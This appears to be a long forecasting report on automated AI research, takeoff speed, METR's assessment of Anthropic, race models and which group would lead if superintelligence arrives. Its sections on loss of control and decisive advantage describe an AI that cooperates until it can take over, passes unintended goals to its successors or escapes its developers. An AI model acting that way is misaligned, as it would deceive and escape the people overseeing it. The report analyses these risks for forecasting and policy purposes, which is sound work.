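This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. With the other values unchanged, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, which the estimated 9 percent already exceeds. The threshold could also be higher, because total research effort may have been growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of it has achieved less. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research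 compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The loop can also weaken as it runs. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by 90 percent reduces the total by 45 percent, and eliminating it reduces the total by half. After that, progress stalls unless AI can improve the other process. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

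The supply of chips for experiments also limits research, whether the researchers are human or AI. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for work other than final training runs. Labs could also run short of good data, or of compute for training and for running AI researchers.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition from the ratio

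R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is the boost a better model could give to later research, χ is the share of that boost that survives review, testing and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. R doesn't depend on the overall speed of research, so a rich lab can advance very quickly while its R is below 1, and a lab whose R has just passed 1 may look ordinary. Rapid benchmark gains alone are therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself.

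An improvement also can't speed up AI-run research until it is built into the next AI model. In Burtsev's model, however much research a lab does, the extra progress can't grow faster than ln(R) divided by the time between finding an improvement and having a better AI researcher. If R is 1.5 and that time is six months, the extra progress takes at least ten months to double.

Copying between labs can strengthen the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two labs has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from copying the other's. Neither lab could sustain an acceleration alone, but with copying the ratio rises to 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

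### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's model, set out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), divides the path to superintelligence into milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | Can replace a lab's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the lab no longer needs human researchers |
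| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the lab's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beats the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

TED-AI would not be enough for a yes to Question A, because the rule requires a system to win 90 percent of the blind comparisons. A system that only equals the best specialists would win about half.

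In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding, so the lab can set up experiments faster. Faster setup helps less and less as the lab runs out of chips to run the experiments on. The next stage therefore depends on making more progress per experiment, which takes *research taste*, or skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

Once AI runs all of the research, the pace of progress depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and the lab has to wait for more compute. Both outcomes occur in the model's simulations, and some runs go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30 percent chance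 that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are its developers' guesses. The model also gives only a very rough estimate of general ability from research ability. This is a problem for Question A because most of the 100 kinds of work in the test have nothing to do with AI research.

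### Three anchors and a simple forecast

The AI Futures Project estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending each of three trends, which it calls anchors, to the level such a system would need.

These forecasts originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it has doubled every seven months since 2019 but every four months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute and can't keep growing so fast. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of a month or of many years.

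Revenue is easy to observe and shows what customers think AI is worth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a lab sells instead of using for research, and no particular level of revenue would show that an automated coder had arrived.

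The AI Futures Project gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers, because the finish line is clearer. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimated that uplift was 2x, that the quantity (uplift − 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed that AI adds, since an uplift of 1x means no help at all. The time remaining is

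doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

With Kokotajlo's numbers, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months. Changing the inputs gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.66 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
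| 2x | 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 6.57 | 53 | January 2031 |

An error in current uplift matters less than an error in the doubling time, because halving (uplift − 1) adds just one doubling to the forecast, while a longer doubling time lengthens every doubling. The threshold matters even less, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds under four months.

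All five rows give dates well before 2036, but only for the automated coder. They also assume that uplift keeps growing exponentially, which is based on poor measurements. METR's experiments put the speedup for software developers at 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR said in February 2026 that its newer data were unreliable and probably understated the speedup, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's survey of its staff's use of AI was little help in judging risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

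The amount of code written doesn't show how much AI has sped up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, examines how such an increase could translate into faster research. If coding had taken half of everyone's time and each idea needed a fixed amount of code and other work, even instant coding could only have doubled output. The amount of code would also have at most doubled, so an eightfold rise suggests that staff are using more code per good idea, for example by testing ideas that they would once have skipped.

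### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was done. It ran at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

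METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not be surprising.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR fitted a trend to the models' scores and found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses of the same scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

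When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do, which would make the Anthropic-only series the better guide. Public data don't show which explanation is right, so forecasters should treat 1.4 as a serious possibility.

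Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more compute than the trend, which would make the jump temporary. Scores for Anthropic's newer unreleased models fit that explanation poorly, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

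METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 percent. Other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

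METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had mixed incentives, since rapid progress might attract both investors and regulators.

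Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

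### Twice the progress, ten times the labour

A lab whose progress doubles because of AI must be getting far more than a 2x speedup from each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.)

Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If these two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine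 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 times after several months.

That is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff report informally. A 10x uplift would give every researcher ten days of working time per calendar day. It would help more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and researchers need to do 3.2 times as much work, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's extrapolation, in which the speedup compounds and superintelligence arrives within a year, starts from the higher figure.

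### The November forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days after METR published its study. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures imply roughly the same, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72. This estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

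Kokotajlo had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of the project's forecasters expected one in 2027, and their chances for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
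| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree more than they would if their inputs were independent, because several use Anthropic's own reports and METR's study was the biggest single influence on the final forecasts. The last row is also weak because it keeps only the runs that match the speedup, which are a small, unusual part of a model that had just predicted poorly. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. When the forecasters also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the date moved later.

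The project has revised its dates a lot before. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding at around 2032, three to five years later than its predecessor. Less than a year after that model, the forecasters expected AI to take over all of the research by 2027. Large revisions are reasonable after surprising evidence, but they are also a reason to keep a wide range of dates.

Every November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster has to account for a possible slowdown. Suppose the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50 percent without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date. The unconditional chance is then 0.75 × 50, or about 38 percent. The 50 and 25 percent figures are also linked, because governments are more likely to intervene if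 TED-AI looks close.

*Automating AI Research*, which Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in May, before METR's study, also forecasts automated research soon. It gives at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. But that survey is older than most of the evidence here, and the 69-year gap between the two dates suggests that few respondents had a settled view.

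Whether superintelligence arrives by 2036 depends less on the exact year of the first superhuman AI researcher than on how quickly AI improves afterward. Even if that researcher arrives in 2030 instead of 2027, six years remain. The chance of superintelligence then depends mainly on whether research taste keeps improving faster than ideas get harder to find. If it doesn't, the chance depends mainly on how much compute the lab can add by 2036.

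### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. As Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

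These proofs are strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what people have written. They also required long chains of reasoning in which one mistake would have invalidated the result. Anyone who had thought AI's capacity for originality was very limited should now raise their estimate of the chance that AI reaches superintelligence.

How much to raise it depends on whether other work resembles mathematics. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof, so a developer can reward correct attempts in training, and a model can easily discard thousands of failures. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding, but more slowly at the rest. Software tasks differ in the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that by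 March 2026 AI could complete, half the time, some easily checked programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. It estimated that tasks would have to be much shorter for AI to complete them 90 percent of the time.

The test for Question A covers 100 kinds of work, including some that are hard to score, so excellent proofs alone would earn a system only a few passes. The leading models have not met Epoch AI's standard for its own office work, which suggests that much remains to be done.

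AI research lies between mathematics and office work in how easily results can be checked. A lab can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but it may need a long training run to learn whether a new design works at full scale. Anthropic says Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. The Unique Games proof makes that weakness look less permanent, because finding the proof required choosing a promising construction. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

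So the proofs should shorten forecasts for automated AI research more than forecasts for superintelligence across all cognitive work.

### The case for slower change

Critics of fast forecasts often start from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a job. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

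If AI does 90 percent of the work 20 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 6.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make the job only 10 times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies this reasoning to AI research, where some activities, such as waiting for a training run or fixing a data center, may be hard to automate for years.

One reply is that the share of work that stays slow isn't fixed. A lab with abundant AI labour can reorganise its work around the slow steps, for example by choosing research that needs fewer experiments or stopping bad runs early. Amdahl's law also limits speedups only while people still do some of the work. METR, which had access to the internal data, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one year, and Anthropic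 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Another objection is that the recent speedup may have ordinary causes. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued in 2025 that competition between companies was probably the biggest driver of progress. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. If METR's 80 percent is too high, part of the acceleration would not come from the loop and could disappear once competition eases or funding runs short.

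In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors. They argue that AI methods, the products built on them, and people's adoption of those products each advance at their own pace, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that more intelligence always brings much better results. In forecasting political events, for example, they expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

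Adoption has been slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

But the loop can run without most of those firms. It depends on adoption by the labs' own researchers, who have taken up AI very quickly. A lab could build superintelligence while hospitals and banks were still testing older models. Slow adoption elsewhere would matter indirectly, by limiting the revenue that pays for chips. So far that revenue has grown fast enough to support more compute, even though executives see little benefit from AI.

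Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the limits of intelligence bears more directly on Question A. If chance or missing information caps performance in more than five of the 100 kinds of work, no system, however capable, will beat the best specialists in 90 percent of comparisons in those kinds. The panel would have to choose kinds of work where it is possible to improve on the best specialists. Otherwise, the answer could be no for reasons that have little to do with AI.

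None of these objections rules out a fast takeoff. In July 2026, METR published a note by two of the economists behind the feedback model, who listed ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and compute and improvements that help only with AI research. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these.

Data could be the hardest limit to overcome for work that takes a long time to judge. A model can attempt thousands of proofs in a day, but it may need months to find out whether it managed a project well. If learning to manage projects took ten consecutive rounds of six-month projects, it would take five years. Faster AI research could shorten that only by finding ways to learn from fewer rounds, from simulations, or from records of past projects.

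## Working out who would lead if superintelligence arrives

A forecast that superintelligence will exist by 2036 does not specify who would have it. Question B is who would lead on the day it arrives, and there are four main possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Answer to Question B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first lab pulls away | Its research speeds up well before anyone else's, and its methods stay secret | US labs, if the lab is American and private |
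| Several labs arrive close together | Rivals automate research at about the same time, or a shared limit such as chip supply holds the leader back | Depends on who arrives first, even if only by a week |
| The methods or weights spread | Someone publishes, leaks or steals them | Open-weight models, if people can download a near equal that day |
| No human group stays in charge | Nobody can stop or modify the system | Another holder |

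One outcome can also lead to another. Within a few months, a lab could pull ahead of its rivals, have its model weights stolen and then lose control of the system.

A close finish between US labs looks plausible because at least two of them are automating their research at about the same time. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

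### What happens to a four-month lag

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's research starts running at ten times its old pace. The gap is easiest to measure in months of old-pace progress, meaning what a lab achieved in a month before the speedup. It starts at 4. Each month the leader gains 10 and a follower still at the old pace gains 1, so after *t* months the gap is

4 + 9*t*

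After four months, the gap is 40 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower has only just reached the point where the leader's speedup began. If the follower's research now speeds up tenfold too, the gap stays the same. The follower is still four calendar months behind, but the leader makes 40 months of old-pace progress in that time.

The table shows how other assumptions change the result. Unless otherwise noted, the follower speeds up when it reaches the leader's starting point.

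| Assumption | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The follower never speeds up | 40 | 112 |
| The follower also reaches 10x | 40 | 40 |
| Copying takes the follower to 5x immediately, then it reaches 10x | 8 | 8 |
| Each lab runs at 10x for three months, then returns to the old pace | 31 | 4 |
| Chips limit both labs to 3x | 12 | 12 |
| Chips limit the leader to 3x and the follower to 2x | 12 | 20 |

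Early copying matters a lot because the follower spends less time at the old pace while the leader moves faster. If the loop is short, the leader is 31 months ahead for about a month, and by the end of month seven the gap is back to 4 months. A short loop therefore gives a lasting advantage only if the leader can use its lead quickly or stop the follower from starting its own loop.

Sustaining AI progress at ten times the old pace for a whole year is a demanding assumption. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 20 percent chance that a software-driven intelligence explosion would compress more than ten years of AI progress into one. Burtsev adds that a self-improvement loop can stop when ideas become too hard to find and start again after a breakthrough. The breakthrough could happen at a different lab, which might then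 take the lead.

A takeoff would probably accelerate gradually rather than jump to a new pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts, in which half the progress comes in the last three months. A rival four months behind on the same path would be only about 41 percent of the way there when the leader finished.

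A fast takeoff also makes it much harder for open-weight models to meet the 4-point rule. If capabilities improved at ten times the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured up to early 2026, an open-weight model could trail the leader by no more than about ten days. Staying that close is very unlikely unless the leader publishes its own weights or someone leaks them.

### The argument that a small lead is decisive

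According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the argument say that once AI does the research, the lab with the best AI also has the best researchers, so its lead keeps growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because in that time AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it. The leader could then develop much better missile defences, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and use them to force every other AI programme to stop.

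In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo used historical cases in which one side had better technology to argue that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He later explained a flaw in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. When the whole field speeds up, followers reach the leader's current level sooner, so the lead gets shorter in calendar time. If everyone goes ten times as fast, a four-month lead shrinks to about 12 days. The leader keeps its four months only if its own research causes most of the acceleration and others can't use the results.

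The argument depends heavily on secrecy, which is hard to maintain while selling the product. In Whitfill's example on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and a fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. Others in the discussion replied that a lab could keep its best models internal or limit how much computation outsiders can buy. Either choice would reduce the lab's revenue, though a lab that expects to reach superintelligence within months may not mind.

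Chips are another obstacle. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The last two depend on factories that no AI lab owns. If software gains run out, the leader will need TSMC and the memory makers, which also supply its rivals. That would give other companies and governments time to respond, though a US lab would still have far more chips than a Chinese one.

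The leader's own government could take control of the project, which would change the answer to Question B to *another holder*. A rival government could attack the leader's data centers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites proposals in which the US and China would use that threat to enforce cooperation. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy that would prepare the US government by tracking AI computing at home and abroad and drawing up emergency plans.

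But a fast takeoff leaves governments little time. If progress runs ten times as fast, a 30-day review spans what used to be ten months of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast. The leader gains an advantage if its rivals need months to agree on a response.

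The leader also needs time to turn ability into power. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a small advantage in models would become military domination when wars also depend on manufacturing, energy and logistics. A superintelligence could design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build thousands of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need long or expensive experiments. The strongest counterargument is that hacking needs no new factories, so if a lead becomes decisive within months, it will probably be through cyberattacks.

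### How long an economic lead takes to grow

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulates two economies after one gains a head start of 3 to 24 months in AI. The leader earns more from its AI, spends some of that money on hardware, and learns from using its systems. Copying and wear on equipment narrow the gap between the two economies.

The leader loses much of its speedup in this model. Sytsma considers a case where the leader's software progress becomes four times as fast while the follower's stays the same. He assumes that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speedup remains after copying, which leaves only an eighth of the extra speed as a lasting advantage. That alone would widen the technology gap by about 65 percent a year.

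The economies converged in about 20 percent of the runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the inequality more extreme. When capital could adjust quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one. In 96 percent of the runs that reached this gap, better AI directly sped up further AI progress. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it, much longer than the military version of the argument suggests.

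These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for the strength of the AI feedback, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. A range centred on zero would have produced more convergence.

The results on late intervention are more informative because they compare runs with and without AI feedback. Once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, Sytsma let the follower respond, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and infrastructure. The strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without AI feedback, but only 12 percent of runs with it. If the feedback is strong, measures such as chip restrictions need to start before the lead is obvious.

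### If someone steals the researcher

A rival that stole a superhuman AI researcher would get the means to build the next one, rather than just the better product it would get from stealing an ordinary model. In the tenfold example, the leader's gap after two months is 22 months of progress at the old pace. A rival that copied the leader's system at that point would close the gap at once. If the rival had only enough chips to run at half the leader's pace, it would then fall behind again by five months of old-pace progress each month.

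If a US lab builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal its training method, and possibly its weights. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that labs shouldn't build more capable AI until they can keep out a hostile state. One of his examples is a July break-in at OpenAI by the security startup Hacktron, which took over two employee accounts. The break-in is good evidence of weak security, but reaching staff accounts is easier than removing several terabytes of weights unnoticed.

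Limits on outgoing data could do a lot to protect the leader's advantage during a fast takeoff. If the weights took up 4 terabytes and a thief could move 50 gigabytes a day without detection (both invented figures), the theft would take 80 days. If the leader were progressing at ten times its earlier pace, it would make as much progress in those 80 days as it used to make in about 26 months, and the stolen model would be that far behind by the time the thief could run it. A training recipe is much smaller, so these limits would do little to protect it.

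Theft changes the answer to Question B only if the thief publishes the weights or reaches superintelligence first. It could still change how the leader behaves. A lab four months ahead can spend up to four months on safety checks without losing first place, but it may feel it has no time to spare if its weights have just been stolen.

### If nobody stays in charge

The decisive-lead argument assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect humanity to lose control largely agree with the argument's supporters about how fast AI will develop, but disagree about whether anyone will know how to control a superintelligence by the time one is built. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to make even a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A system with different goals could pass them on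 to the successors it designs.

Loss of control could be sudden, if a system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. It could also be gradual, if companies and governments hand over decisions to AI to avoid falling behind others that do. Competition makes both more likely because it gives labs less time for testing and more reason to delegate to AI.

Bauschard raises a related problem for people who want the US to win the race. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is hard to see why the US should expect to keep control of it. The more decisive the lead, the more its value depends on first solving the problem of how to control AI.

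Question B will capture only some of these cases because it applies on the day superintelligence arrives. The answer would not change if the system escaped a month later, or if people gradually handed it control over five years. A forecaster who cares about human control should therefore also ask whether the developer can still shut the system down a year after it arrives.

### What race models say about the prize

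Economists model this competition as one in which each lab chooses how fast to go. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a prize but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

In Gan's model, three labs compete during the 18-month takeoff. Each puts half its compute into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety research. A catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, wipes out every lab's payoff. Delay helps because it gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous.

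A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if that removes enough danger. The required reduction in total hazard is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r*, the monthly discount rate, is 0.25 percent. The contest's sensitivity, *κ*, is 7.5 percent per month of head start, and *π*, the prize's share of the industry's final value, is one half. With three labs, the result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, a month's delay would need to remove only 0.25 percent, because no lab would lose ground and the labs would count all of the danger.

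| Case in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab adopts the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as a common rule would achieve.

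The size of these effects depends on strong assumptions. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan chose the contest's sensitivity so that labs would use half their compute for research, so the model isn't evidence that real labs would race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a shared rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain than when it starts at 75 percent. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous AI models.

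The 69-month figure is especially hard to believe. Under the common rule, labs spend 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research while their total compute doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over 69 months. Customers would have to pay for that growth while models improved very slowly. The version that limits delay to 12 months is more realistic, and it still gives a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

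Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion for very dangerous technology in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they could settle into either racing or restraint, and when it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable. These firms can reward a rival for slowing down if they see what it is doing, whereas Gan's labs can't because they choose one research share for the whole takeoff. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new abilities for a while, as AI labs do now.

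Restraint also affects who leads. In the cautious equilibrium, the leader eventually pauses while the follower continues until it catches up, so the two firms tend to end up level. A US lab that paused this way would give up its lead over the next lab, which might be Chinese.

Trust also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. When trust is very low, both keep going until disaster. Faster detection of a rival's decision can make matters worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

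*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries instead of firms. A stable pause is possible under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When both sides are sure it can be built and don't fear a catastrophe enough, the country behind becomes desperate and the one ahead becomes overconfident. Convincing governments that a small lead will be decisive could therefore help cause a race, which would make that lead dangerous.

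### Publishing a superintelligence

The strongest argument for open weights starts with the danger of one group having unchecked power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main risks, and they want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI. If everyone had the weights, no company or president could switch off everyone else's access. Outside researchers could also search the model itself for hidden goals, instead of relying on reports like METR's, from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

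In Gan's economic model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to rush, and labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals.

Burtsev's model gives the opposite result. With illustrative parameters, an open network of labs takes 2.8 years to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, while closed labs take 6.1 years, because labs in the open network build on each other's improvements. The two results differ because Burtsev fixes how hard the labs work, while Gan lets them choose but assumes that pooling their findings doesn't make research faster. In practice, openness would probably both speed up research and change how hard labs work, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

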